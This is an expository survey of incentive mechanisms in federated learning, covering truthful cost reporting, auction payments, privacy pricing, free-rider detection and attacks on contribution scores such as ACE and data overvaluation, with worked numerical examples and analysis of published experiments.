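A client whose stated cost is at the median wins half the time. One whose stated cost is higher or lower than 90% of the others wins only 18% of the time. Exaggerating therefore seems risky, because it could make the client's stated cost the highest in its group.

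### Is the truth the best entry in the contest?

Bornstein and colleagues' main theorem is that each client does best by reporting its true cost and using the amount of data it would have used alone. The proof relies on the assumption that clients know nothing about one another's costs, so each considers its own cost equally likely to be above or below any other client's. They therefore set $F$ to one half at the client's true cost.

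The paper's argument depends heavily on that assumption. The objections that follow are inferences from the published formulas, and the paper does not discuss them. A client is most likely to win if it reports the median of the stated costs, whatever its true cost is. It therefore does best by reporting its true cost only if it believes that cost is the median.

Suppose a small hospital knows that its cost is higher than 90% of the others'. It has an 18% chance of winning if it reports its true cost and a 50% chance if it reports the median, so it should understate its cost. Real hospitals may well know roughly how their costs compare. In Bornstein and colleagues' skin-cancer example, the small hospital is short of resources and could easily guess that its costs are above average.

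The clients' beliefs also cannot all be correct. Each expects to win half the time, but only one client in three can win.

Without the assumption about beliefs, FACT is not truthful in the paper's strict sense, which requires that telling the truth be a client's best choice whatever the other clients do. If a hospital with a cost of 0.01 faces two rivals that both state 0.02, it cannot win by telling the truth, but it has a one-in-three chance if it also states 0.02. If every client states the same figure, any client that departs from it is sure to lose, so the clients could settle on any number. Their reports would then give the server no information about costs.

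This may matter less than it seems. Once the hospital has paid the fee, its loss before any prize is $A/m + cm$, where $c$ is its true cost. That loss doesn't depend on the cost it states, so the hospital does best with 100 records whether or not it lies in the contest. On these formulas, the fee alone prevents free riding, and a false report affects only who wins the prize.

However, the fee works only if the server knows how many records each client used. If the hospital uses none but claims to have used 1,000, its fee and penalty come to about 0.02 instead of 0.67, and its total loss is 0.52 instead of 2. It would also gain by using none and claiming the expected 100. It would then pay the usual 0.67, but its total loss would be 1.17.

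The larger claim would also give the hospital 83% of the weight in the shared model, because FACT weights clients by their sample counts. The hospital would have to send a fabricated update, which could ruin the model it hopes to use. The smaller claim carries less of that risk. FACT thus shifts the problem from false costs, which a server usually cannot check at all, to false sample counts, which leave some evidence.

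### What the FACT experiments tested

Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers with 16 clients, each holding 3,125 images from CIFAR-10 or 3,750 from MNIST. They set the cost per image so that a client training alone would choose to use that many. They tested one IID and two non-IID divisions of the data. Compared with training alone, FACT reduced the average client's loss by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and up to four on MNIST.

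Clients did best when they reported their true costs, and steadily worse the more they overstated or understated them. But this result follows from how the researchers simulated the contest. For each client, they drew rival costs from a normal distribution centred on that client's true cost, with a standard deviation of one tenth of it. Each client's true cost was therefore the median of the distribution of its rivals' costs. Under the formula for the chance of winning, overstating the true cost by 10% reduces the chance from 50% to about 27%, and overstating it by 20% reduces it to about 4%.

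A harder test would draw all the clients' costs from a single distribution, so that some were high and others low. The formula predicts that most clients would then gain by reporting costs closer to the middle.

The third experiment used photographs of skin lesions, divided equally among ten simulated hospitals. FACT reduced the hospitals' loss by about 66% compared with training alone, and hospitals again did best by reporting honestly. Because the hospitals had equal shares of the images, the experiment did not cover the case of a small hospital with unusually high data costs.

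All three experiments measured FACT's benefits against clients training alone. Ordinary federated learning gave a lower average loss than FACT when every client contributed its full amount, but Bornstein and colleagues argue that selfish clients would contribute less. Their analysis assumes that the server is honest.

### Paying the threshold price

In an auction, a client overstates its cost to be paid more for the same work. Suppose the server now needs two of the three hospitals from the earlier example, whose costs are 10, 14 and 20. If it paid each winner its own bid, the hospital with a cost of 14 would make no profit by bidding honestly and a profit of 5 by bidding 19.

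The server can avoid this by paying each winner its threshold price, the highest bid that would still have won. For the hospitals with costs of 10 and 14, the threshold price is 20, the losing hospital's bid. The table shows what happens when one hospital changes its bid and the others stay honest.

| Hospital's true cost | Bid | Selected? | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | Yes | 20 | 6 |
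| 14 | 19 | Yes | 20 | 6 |
| 14 | 21 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 13 | Yes | 14 | −6 |

A false bid can change whether a hospital wins, but not how much it is paid if it wins. If the hospital would win either way, lying gains it nothing. If lying makes it lose, it gives up a profit. If lying makes it win when an honest bid would have lost, the payment is less than its true cost.

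The argument holds only if the selection rule is monotone, meaning that a selected client would still be selected if it bid less. Otherwise there might be no single threshold. A rule that selects the lowest bids is monotone, but more complicated rules need a proof.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to cases where the server must choose a whole group. If the server wants the cheapest group that can do the job, it pays each winner

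$$p_i = C_{-i} - (C - b_i)$$

Here $C$ is the total of the bids in the cheapest group, $b_i$ is the winner's own bid, and $C_{-i}$ is the total for the cheapest group without that winner. For the hospital with a cost of 10, the cheapest group without it would cost 34, and the other winner bids 14. The hospital therefore receives $34 - 14 = 20$, the same as under the threshold rule. Its own bid cancels out because $C$ includes it.

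To get truthful bids, the server in the example pays 40 for work that costs the hospitals 24. If the server needed all three hospitals, there would be no threshold, since each would be selected however much it asked for.

### Truthful bids in federated bandits

*Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies threshold payments to a type of federated learning in which clients repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. For example, a recommendation service suggests an article and observes whether the reader opens it. Clients improve faster if they share what they have learned, but sharing has a cost, so the server pays them. In an earlier scheme, the server paid each client whatever cost the client reported, which gave clients a direct reason to exaggerate.

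Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments would remove the incentive to overstate costs, but they require the server to find the exact cheapest group of clients, which can take too long when there are many possible groups. If the server uses an approximate answer instead, VCG payments may no longer make honesty the best choice. Wei and colleagues therefore designed Truth-FedBan, an approximate selection method that is still monotone, meaning that a selected client would also have been selected if it had reported a lower cost.

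The server starts with a small budget and adds clients that fit within it, taking first those that offer the most information for their reported cost. If the resulting group does not provide enough information, the server raises the budget slightly and starts again. Once the group provides enough, the server pays each selected client its threshold price. The hard part of the proof is showing that a client never loses its place by lowering its bid, since changing one bid can alter the final budget and the whole group.

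A client whose information the server cannot do without could still demand an unlimited payment. Wei and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the server sets its information requirement low enough. This result is in tension with their guarantee of near-optimal learning. With 25 clients, that guarantee requires the selected group to reach at least 96% of the maximum on their measure of information, while the highest requirement that is sure to leave no client indispensable falls towards zero as training continues. Both conditions are sufficient, so a server might do well without meeting them, but Wei and colleagues do not prove that it can always learn near-optimally and avoid indispensable clients at the same time.

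In simulations with 25 clients, Wei and colleagues made one randomly chosen client misreport its cost throughout while the rest reported honestly. Under Truth-FedBan, neither understating nor overstating helped the client. When it understated its cost, the server selected it more often but paid it less than the work cost, so it lost money overall. Overstating put it at risk of not being selected.

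Under a simpler selection rule, which should also make honesty the best choice in each round, the client that overstated its cost ended up slightly better off. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the costs it saved by taking part less often, but that explanation is incomplete because an honest winner should never lose money in a round. The gain may have come from effects that build up over several rounds, or from chance. The proof for Truth-FedBan also covers only one round at a time, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a client could profit by planning ahead, for example by overstating its cost until it became indispensable.

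### When many clients overstate

Wei and colleagues then increased the share of clients that misreported from none to all. As more clients overstated their costs, the server paid more, but the quality of the learning hardly changed.

If all three hospitals in the auction double their bids, to 20, 28 and 40, the server still selects the same two. But the threshold is now 40 instead of 20, so it pays 80 in total instead of 40. The winners are paid more because the losing hospital exaggerated its cost, not because of their own lies.

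That hospital gains nothing from its false bid unless the winners share their profits with it or the three agree to take turns. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the result as collusion. But they assigned clients to misreport in their simulation instead of letting them choose, so the simulation shows how much damage widespread lying would do, but not how likely it is.

The true cost of the work, by contrast, was highest when about half the clients misreported, and it returned to its original level when all of them did. A likely reason is that when only some clients overstate their costs, the server can rank them wrongly and choose an expensive honest client over a cheap one that exaggerated. If all exaggerate to a similar extent, the ranking is correct again, even though the prices are too high.

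### An auction for repeated selection

A server may want to know more than cost when it selects clients. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction for vehicles that train a shared model over many rounds. Vehicles report the energy they need for training, the state of their radio connection and how many examples they have in each category of data. The server tracks which categories the model has trained on least and gives a higher quality score to vehicles with data in those categories. In each round, it selects the group with the highest total quality minus energy cost.

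The payments are a variant of VCG. A selected vehicle pays a deposit before training and receives a fixed reward afterwards. When the two payments are combined, the fixed reward cancels out, and an honest vehicle's profit equals the amount it adds to the total. The deposit also discourages vehicles from dropping out midway.

For example, suppose the total is 50 with one vehicle and 44 without it, and the vehicle's energy cost is 5. The vehicle receives a net payment of 11 and makes a profit of 6. If it claims an energy cost of 9, it still receives 11. If it claims 12, the stated total with the vehicle falls to 43, so the server leaves the vehicle out and the vehicle loses its profit.

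The same formula does not protect the server from false claims about data. The net payment increases with the vehicle's quality score, which the server calculates from the vehicle's own description of its data. If a false description raised the score by 4, the vehicle would receive 15 and make a profit of 10. This is an inference from the payment rule. Tan and colleagues argue that vehicles have little reason to lie, because they do not know which categories are scarce, and claiming too much data in one category can reduce the score. That makes a successful lie harder to plan, but a vehicle that guessed correctly would still gain.

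Repeated selection may give vehicles another reason to overstate their costs. To give every vehicle a chance, the server lowers a vehicle's quality score each time that vehicle is selected, by 5% in the simulations. A vehicle might overstate its energy cost to avoid selection in a round with little profit and keep its score high for a better one. VCG makes honesty the best choice within a single round but does not account for later rounds.

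The simulations by Tan and colleagues support the selection method but do not test whether vehicles report honestly, since they include no false reports. On MNIST with non-IID data, the method reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 92.4% when the server selected vehicles at random. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 56.7%, compared with 54.5% for random selection.

### False reports about privacy

A client can also misstate its privacy cost, which an auditor could not look up. Clients can protect their records by adding random noise to their updates, and differential privacy measures this protection with a number called the privacy budget, $\varepsilon$. A larger budget means less noise, a more useful update and less privacy.

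Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy as Commodity*, treat the budget as something clients sell. They assume that a client with valuation $v$ bears a cost of $v\varepsilon$. It could lie about either number. The paper describes a threshold auction, called PAC, in which the server arranges the $n$ valuations from lowest to highest and buys from the first $k$ clients. With $B$ to spend, it uses the largest $k$ for which

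$$\frac{v_k}{n-k} \le \frac{B}{k}$$

Each selected client accepts a privacy budget of $1/(n-k)$ and receives either $B/k$ or $v_{k+1}/(n-k)$, whichever is smaller.

Suppose five clients have valuations of 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, and the server has 6 to spend. It buys from the first two, each with a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of one third, and pays each of them 2, which covers their privacy costs of 0.67 and 1.33. The second client would receive the same payment for claiming any valuation up to 6, and would lose the sale if it claimed more. If the third client claimed 3 instead of 6, the server would buy from three clients, each with a privacy budget of one half. The third client would then receive 2 for a privacy loss that it values at 3. Lying about $\varepsilon$ would change nothing, because the server gives all the selected clients the same privacy budget.

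Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network, MFG-RegretNet, to run the auction for large numbers of clients. It pays each client a learned fraction of its bid, so a client could increase its payment by bidding more. During training, the researchers repeatedly searched for profitable lies and adjusted the network to reduce the gains from them. The resulting auction is only approximately truthful. In tests, clients gained less by lying under this network than under the other learned auctions, and almost nothing under PAC and VCG. The search can miss some profitable lies, so the true gains may be larger than those measured.

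With a budget of 50, MFG-RegretNet paid out all 50, while PAC paid about 8. The clients' total payments minus their privacy costs came to 37.2 with MFG-RegretNet and 4.1 with PAC. Sun and colleagues call this figure social welfare, but it leaves out what the buyer spends, so higher payments raise it automatically. The higher payments did not produce a better model in the hardest MNIST test, where accuracy was 84.8% with MFG-RegretNet and 84.9% with PAC. MFG-RegretNet was up to 100 times faster with 500 clients, but PAC took only about 0.15 seconds, so the saving would matter little unless there were far more clients.

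### Charging for noise the server cannot see

A client that has sold some of its privacy could still add more noise than it promised. Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, consider a server that cannot measure the noise and has to ask clients how much they value privacy. Each client balances its own privacy against the accuracy of the shared model, but ignores the harm its noise does to others. They prove that the resulting total cost can be arbitrarily many times the lowest achievable cost.

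Their solution is to charge each client according to how far its update lies from the average:

$$\text{charge}_i = \beta_i\,(w_i - \bar w)^2 - q$$

Here $w_i$ is the client's noisy update, $\bar w$ is the average of all the updates, $\beta_i$ is the rate the server sets, and $q$ is a refund. Noise tends to push an update away from the average, so a client that adds more noise can expect to pay more. With 100 clients, the part of the expected charge that a client controls is about $0.98\beta_i$ times its noise variance. Doubling the typical size of its noise quadruples that part. The server sets the refund so that charges and refunds balance on average.

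Hong and Duan show that the right rates minimize the total cost when the server knows how much each client values privacy. The method depends on noise being the only reason for updates to differ. In a non-IID system, a children's hospital might pay more than the others even if it added no noise.

If the server has to ask clients about their preferences, it needs a further reward for honest answers. Hong and Duan design one for clients with either low or high sensitivity to privacy. The server knows the probability of each type but not which type each client is. It pays clients more when the number reporting low sensitivity is likely given those probabilities. If the two types are equally likely and 90 out of 100 clients report low sensitivity, the reward almost disappears.

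This works well against a lie that all clients of one type tell together, but less well against a single liar. With 100 clients and equal probabilities, the chance of exactly 50 low types is 7.96%, and the chance of 51 is 7.80%. One false report would therefore reduce this part of the reward by only about 2%, and the other payments would have to provide most of the deterrent. Hong and Duan compare cases in which all clients of a type behave alike, and explain the reward by what would happen if others of the same type lied too. A threshold auction does not need to assume that clients of a type behave alike.

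The pricing scheme reduced the total cost in an MNIST simulation with 100 clients of the two types. The reduction was greatest when the types were equally common, because clients' interests then differed most.

### Setting the price without asking

A server can also avoid asking clients about their costs. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, treat the cost per record as known, and suggest that a platform could fix a price for each labelled example, meter computing use or agree rates in a contract. In their setup, each client wants the shared model to reach a certain accuracy on its own kind of data, and could get the server to assign more of the work to others by lying about what that data looks like.

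Procaccia and colleagues propose paying each client exactly what its contribution costs, plus or minus a fixed amount. The client then has no reason to avoid work. It cares only about whether the model is accurate enough for its data, and describing that data honestly is the best way to ensure that. VCG would also make honesty the best choice, but it requires the server to find the cheapest set of contributions, which they prove is computationally intractable.

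The rule would fail if clients stated their own costs. A hospital that supplied 100 records at a true cost of 0.01 each would receive 1 if it was honest and 4 if it claimed 0.04. A fixed price avoids this problem, but if the server sets it too low, hospitals with high costs will refuse to take part, and if the price is too high, the server overpays everyone.

The server also needs money to reimburse clients. Procaccia and colleagues show that, for two clients and a broad class of simple payment rules, full reimbursement is the only rule that keeps clients honest when the server uses an approximate plan. The server can recover some of the expense by charging fixed fees to participants or to later users of the model. FACT needs no outside funding because its prizes come from clients' fees, but those fees cancel the benefit of joining for every client that loses the contest.

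## How do clients fake work or inflate their measured contribution?

A client can skip training and build a fake update from the models the server has already sent it. A client with poor data can use the same approach to appear to be one of the most valuable in the group. A server that measures contributions itself does not have to trust clients' descriptions of their data, but its measurements still depend on what the clients send.

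### Updates from clients that did not train

Suppose the last round moved one parameter of the shared model from 0.50 to 0.60. Three honest hospitals train from that model and return 0.66, 0.69 and 0.72. A free rider that returned 0.60 unchanged would stand out. If it repeats the last change and returns 0.70, its value falls among the honest ones, because training often moves a parameter in the same direction for several rounds.

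*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* tests five kinds of fake update.

| Fake update | How the client makes it | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random update | Draws every change at random from a fixed range | The changes look unlike those of clients that trained |
| Noisy old model | Returns the current model with random noise added | The changes look unlike those of clients that trained |
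| Repeated change | Adds the shared model's last change to the current model | The server knows that change, and two free riders would send identical updates |
| Repeated change with noise | Does the same, then adds random noise | A little noise leaves the copy recognisable, and a lot looks unlike training |
| Repeated change in steps | Spreads the last change over imaginary training steps, with slight noise at each | The result is still close to the last change |

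Some free riders never train, and others stop midway. A hospital might join in good faith but stop training when its computing budget shrinks or a partner becomes a competitor. It might also train honestly for the first few rounds to avoid suspicion later. Either way, it keeps receiving the improved model.

Faked work may not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues made one of ten clients a free rider, choosing the one that contributed least when it was honest. When that client repeated past changes with added noise instead of training, accuracy under ordinary federated averaging changed by less than one percentage point.

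### Detecting clients that stop midway

S2-WEF, the detector proposed in the April 2026 free-rider paper, is based on how often parameters change during training. After each training step, a client records which parameters in the model's second-to-last layer changed by more than the average. At the end of the round, it uploads the counts with its update.

An earlier method, WEF-Defense, adds up each client's counts over all rounds so far and compares the totals across clients. This can expose a client that never trains, but it can miss one that trains in early rounds and then stops, because the honest early counts stay in the total. Using only the current round's counts helps against free riders that submit random noise, but often fails when the free rider repeats the last change.

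S2-WEF therefore has the server work out what a free rider's counts would look like. Suppose the layer has four parameters, which changed by 0.08, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 in the last round. The average is 0.05, so only the first and fourth exceed it. If clients take three training steps per round, a free rider that repeats the last change would report 3, 0, 0 and 3. An honest client might report 2, 1, 0 and 3. The server scores each client's similarity to the simulated counts:

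$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\lVert F_i - F_g \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

Here $F_i$ holds the client's counts, $F_g$ holds the simulated ones, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The honest client scores about 0.67. The free rider's score is enormous because the distance in the denominator is zero.

A second score measures how much each client's counts differ from the other clients', which helps expose random updates. The server then checks whether clients fall into two clearly separate groups on the two scores. It flags the more unusual group if at least half its members exceed the threshold for either score.

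The main tests used ten clients, one of which stopped training after the second round. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) and a table of personal data for predicting income. Testing each dataset with five kinds of fake, on both IID and non-IID data, gave 40 combinations. The paper reports F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of flagged clients that are free riders with the share of free riders that the server flags.

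S2-WEF averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations. The table compares it with Lin and colleagues' 2019 method and with WEF-Defense, using only the current round's counts.

| Data | Fake update | Lin and colleagues' method | WEF-Defense | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | Repeated change | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Repeated change | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Noisy old model | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
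| CIFAR-100, non-IID | Repeated change | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The advantage over WEF-Defense depends on the data. The two methods did equally well on CIFAR-100 and on IID CIFAR-10. The comparison may also understate how well the 2019 method works, because that method must first learn from honest updates, and the experiment redistributed clients' data between that learning stage and the test.

S2-WEF's lowest average was 0.86, for the noisy old model on non-IID income data. In one of five repetitions, the server wrongly flagged an honest client whose counts happened to resemble the simulated ones.

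False alarms were more common when nobody was free riding. The server then flagged 8.8% of honest updates on the income data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or almost one client per round when there were ten. Without the final check against the thresholds, it would have flagged about 18% on both. That check cannot clear the client with the most unusual counts if that client is alone in its group, because the server sets the threshold for unusual counts slightly below the highest score.

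A false alarm under S2-WEF does little harm to an honest client, because the server leaves out the client's update for one round and still sends it the shared model. But a real free rider also receives the model, so detection alone does not remove its reason to cheat. If the server fined or expelled flagged clients, it would need a much lower false alarm rate.

Clients report the counts themselves, so they could falsify these too. The paper acknowledges that a client could train honestly at first, learn what genuine counts look like and later invent similar ones. It suggests choosing a different layer at random, so that the client would have to prepare convincing counts for many layers. The tests also leave out clients that train on only a few of their records. Such a client sends a genuine update and genuine counts, so the server would have to check its sample count, which is harder.

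S2-WEF assumes that fewer than half of the clients are free riders. The paper argues that free riding by a majority would be self-defeating, because the model would probably not improve. That argument is weaker when clients decide separately, since each may stop training in the hope that the others continue.

### The Shapley value for three hospitals

A server that pays for results needs to measure how much each client improved the model. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging what each client adds over every possible order of joining:

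$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(\pi_{<k} \cup \{k\}) - v(\pi_{<k}) \big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $\pi$ is an order in which the clients join, and $\pi_{<k}$ is the group of clients that join before client $k$. The function $v$ gives the value of the model that a group produces, such as its accuracy above random guessing.

Suppose hospital A alone produces a model 18 points better than guessing, and hospitals B and C alone each produce one 12 points better. A and B together reach 27 points, as do A and C, but B and C together reach only 15 because their patients are similar. All three together reach 30.

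| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 7 | 7 |

The three scores add up to 30, the value of the full model. Two clients that make the same difference to every group get the same score. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these two conditions and two more technical ones.

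Leave-one-out takes less computation and measures only how much worse the final model would be without a client. It gives A 15 points but B and C only 3 each, because B and C can largely replace each other. Other methods test each client's own model on the server's data, or measure how closely its update points in the same direction as the average, without comparing groups.

The Shapley value can also reward a client for pretending to be several clients. Hospitals B and C score a total of 14 separately, but would score 13.5 if they merged. A single hospital with both sets of records would therefore gain by registering as two clients. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) cites research by Qi and Zhu in which splitting data for higher rewards makes the shared model worse.

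### Scores can mislead even when clients are honest

A manipulated score is harder to notice if honest scores already vary for no clear reason. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave five clients CIFAR-10 images and replaced an increasing share of their labels with random ones, from none for the first client to all for the fifth. An approximate Shapley value, averaged over ten runs, gave the client with clean labels 20.3% of the total score and the client with 75% random labels 21.8%, the highest share. The differences were smaller than the typical variation between runs, so the score was a poor guide to data quality.

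A score based on the direction of updates ranked the clients correctly under ordinary averaging, with shares from 21.5% down to 17.3%. When the server used Krum, which builds the model from a single client's update, the two clients with the worst labels scored highest. A client can therefore earn a different reward for the same data if the server changes its defence against malicious updates.

Scores also depend on what the server wants the model to do well. Pejo scored clients on accuracy, equal treatment of demographic groups, stability under random noise and resistance to deliberately altered inputs. The four sets of scores were largely unrelated. The hospital that improves the model's accuracy most might do nothing for fairness, or even reduce it.

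### Copying the group to look valuable

ACE, an attack that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, works because a client usually looks valuable when its update resembles the group's average. The dishonest client controls only its own update. It knows which scoring method the server uses, but not the other clients' data, the server's test data or the scores.

The client predicts the next change in the shared model and sends the prediction as its own update. It starts from the last change and adjusts it for the trend in recent changes. As a simplified example, if a parameter rose by 0.14, then 0.12, then 0.10, the client would predict a rise of about 0.08 instead of repeating 0.10. When the prediction looks unreliable, the client sends the last change with noise added.

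The client fakes work and inflates its score at the same time. On one CIFAR-10 model, the prediction took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.1 seconds for honest training.

Xu and colleagues tested two methods that compare groups of clients, one that uses each client's accuracy on the server's data, and two that use the direction of updates. The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10, first when it was honest and then when it used ACE. With ten clients, an equal share would be 10%.

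| Clients' data | Accuracy-based score | Direction-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts, IID | 9.9% → 10.5% | 9.6% → 19.2% |
| Different amounts | 8.6% → 10.6% | 4.5% → 19.6% |
| Different numbers of image categories | 7.9% → 11.5% | 9.6% → 18.9% |

In every case in the table, the client rose from last place to first or second. The direction-based score was easier to inflate because it measures almost exactly what ACE imitates. A client can raise that score further by enlarging its update, which pulls the average towards it. Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough update can raise the client's score to at least that of any chosen rival if the server combines updates by a weighted average.

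The attack did little damage to the model. Compared with honest training, final accuracy ranged from 1.4 points lower to almost 3.8 points higher across the three image datasets and five scoring methods. The largest improvements came when clients held different numbers of categories. In that setting, the attacker replaced an update based on its own poor data with one that reflected other clients' better data.

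Xu and colleagues tested whether five defences against malicious updates, including Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, could find dishonest clients. Although the server was told how many there were, all five methods did worse than random guessing in the tests with IID data. Multi-Krum, for example, identified the attacker in 1.7% of rounds when the server used the accuracy-based score, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten clients at random. Methods that look for distant updates tend to miss a client that deliberately keeps its update near the middle.

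S2-WEF might do better because it is designed to detect imitation, but its tests did not include ACE. S2-WEF bases its simulated counts on the last change in the shared model, and ACE's corrections could make the copy harder to recognise.

### Sabotaging the measurement

A client can train the shared model honestly and cheat only when the server measures contributions. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that score separate blocks of data to select the most useful ones. After the main training, clients train extra models on different combinations of blocks. The server chooses the combinations, but each client controls the data it actually uses.

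Suppose hospital A has one block of adult scans, $a_1$, and one of children's scans, $a_2$, while hospital B has a single block, $b$. If the server treats the blocks as three separate participants, the Shapley formula gives hospital A a total of

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{2}{3}v(a_1a_2b) + \tfrac{1}{3}v(a_1a_2) + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(a_1)+v(a_2)\big] - \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(a_1b)+v(a_2b)\big] - \tfrac{1}{3}v(b)$$

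The minus signs give hospital A a reason to cheat. It helps train the models $a_1b$ and $a_2b$, but its score falls when they do well, because their success makes B's data look more valuable.

Suppose hospital A has two blocks and hospital B has one, and each block alone is worth 12 points. A's two blocks together are worth 18, one of A's blocks combined with B's is worth 21, and all three are worth 27. Hospital A should then score 17 and hospital B should score 10. If A deliberately trains badly in the two runs that combine one of its blocks with B's, so that each run is worth 9 points instead of 21, A's score rises to 21 and B's falls to 6. The shared model does not change, because the clients have already finished training it.

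A client generally gains from sabotaging a run when its share of the blocks in that run is smaller than its share of all blocks. When its share is larger, it gains from doing better than it should, for example by secretly using all its data when the server asked for only one block.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with three simulated rental companies that trained a model to predict apartment rents. The Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley are variants of the Shapley value that weight the combinations differently.

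| Scoring rule | Change in the attacker's score | Change in the other clients' total |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +139% | −70% |
| Leave-one-out | +53,265% | 0% |
| Banzhaf value | +348% | −119% |
| Beta Shapley | +16% | −5% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out figure is so large mainly because the attacker's score when behaving honestly was only about 0.004. In two other tests, where the clients held different kinds of information, the attack raised the Shapley score by 106% and 210%.

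The attack harms the model later, if the server uses the scores to choose data for the next round of training. When the server kept only the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, the attack lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 83.5%. When it kept eight of the twelve blocks, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, because the server discarded less of the useful data.

### What truthful valuation requires

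Truth-Shapley, the rule that Zheng and colleagues propose, first scores each client's complete dataset and only then divides the score among its blocks. For the two hospitals, A's total becomes

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big]$$

With the same figures, A scores 16.5 and B scores 10.5. The shared model, worth $v(AB)$, already exists, and A has no part in training B's model. A can still influence only the run on its own complete data, where a worse result would lower A's score.

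Zheng and colleagues study a broad class of rules in which the scores are weighted sums of the models' values and add up to the value of the full model. They show that such a rule is truthful only if clients' total scores depend solely on training runs with complete datasets, and a client never loses when a run that includes its data does well.

The guarantee requires each client to expect that using all its real data, as instructed, will produce the best model it can, given what it thinks the other clients will supply. The client then maximises its expected score by being honest. This is weaker than the guarantee of the second-lowest-bid auction, which does not depend on clients' beliefs.

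Zheng and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the client chose to use this data for the shared model. But the belief must also hold for the smaller groups that the server tests. Suppose hospital B expects the server to test a model trained only by B and a hospital that treats adults. If the test data also comes mostly from adults, B might expect a better result without its children's scans. A hospital that has found wrong labels since the main training might also expect a better result without those records.

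The assumption also rules out clients that want to damage the model. Zheng and colleagues leave open what happens when a client wants both to damage the model and to raise its own score.

The zero in the table is weak evidence about whether the assumption holds, because the simulated attacker sabotaged a run only when the scoring formula rewarded sabotage, and Truth-Shapley never rewards it. A harder test would give clients mislabelled data or let them search for replacement data that improves their scores.

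The guarantee covers a client's total, but not how the rule divides it among the client's blocks. Under the formulas, a client could still shift credit from one block to another by misreporting the runs that use only some of its blocks. It might do this to get more blocks past the server's selection threshold. Truth-Shapley also takes a lot of computation, because the number of extra training runs can double with each additional client, or with each additional block held by the client with the most blocks.

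### Fitting the server's test

A client that knows the server's test data can train directly for a higher score. Pejo and colleagues gave one of five clients full access to that data and let it see the other clients' updates before sending its own. They describe this as a worst case, which could arise if the client hosts the server or intercepts its messages.

In the third round of one experiment on income data, this attack raised the attacker's approximate Shapley value by 103% with IID data and by 58% with non-IID data. The attacker's leave-one-out score rose by more than 200% in both cases, but from a much smaller starting value. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 61 percentage points around the 58% average.

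Pejo and colleagues report that this self-inflation often lowered the shared model's loss, but they give no figures. They question whether it should count as an attack, because they think the client deserved the higher score for improving the model by the agreed measure.

That conclusion depends on whether the improvement carries over to new data, since a client that trains on the test set can learn the peculiarities of its records. A second test set, hidden from every client, would help separate real improvement from memorised answers.

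The same study also tested an attack that lowers a rival's score, which required only 1% to 3% of the test data. With IID images of clothing, the rival's approximate Shapley value fell by 17% to 31% in single rounds, again with large variation. The attack worked less well on IID income data, where most changes were statistically insignificant.

When an attacker lowered a rival's score, the attacker's own score fell by more. If the attack continued over many rounds, the shared model's loss grew so much that ordinary monitoring would reveal a problem. Self-inflation is harder to notice because it may never make the model worse, which is the usual warning sign.

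### When clients score one another

Without a central server, clients may have to measure contributions themselves. Anada, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) study peer-to-peer learning in *TRIP-Shapley*, where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. In each round, every client calculates how much it and its neighbours improved its model and reports the scores to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the reports and tracks how each contribution spreads through the network, but never sees the models.

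A client can cheat by adding points to its own score or an accomplice's. It can also exaggerate the gain from its training, which it shows by sending its neighbours one model from before training and one from after. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 72%, the client could send a damaged "before" model with 60% accuracy, making the gain look like 12 points instead of 2. Neither lie changes the trained models that clients use, so learning is unaffected.

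TRIP-Shapley defends against each lie. The coordinator compares different neighbours' reports on the same client and replaces reports that differ too much. When a client receives a "before" model that is less accurate than its own, it uses its own model for the comparison.

Anada and colleagues tested both lies together with 25 clients on CIFAR-10. With IID data, the dishonest clients raised their combined score to as much as 4.0 times its honest level, but the defences kept it below 2.2 times. With non-IID data, undefended scores rose to as much as 159 times their honest level, and the defences sharply reduced the inflation. The researchers ran each test only once, and none of the attackers adapted their lies to avoid detection.

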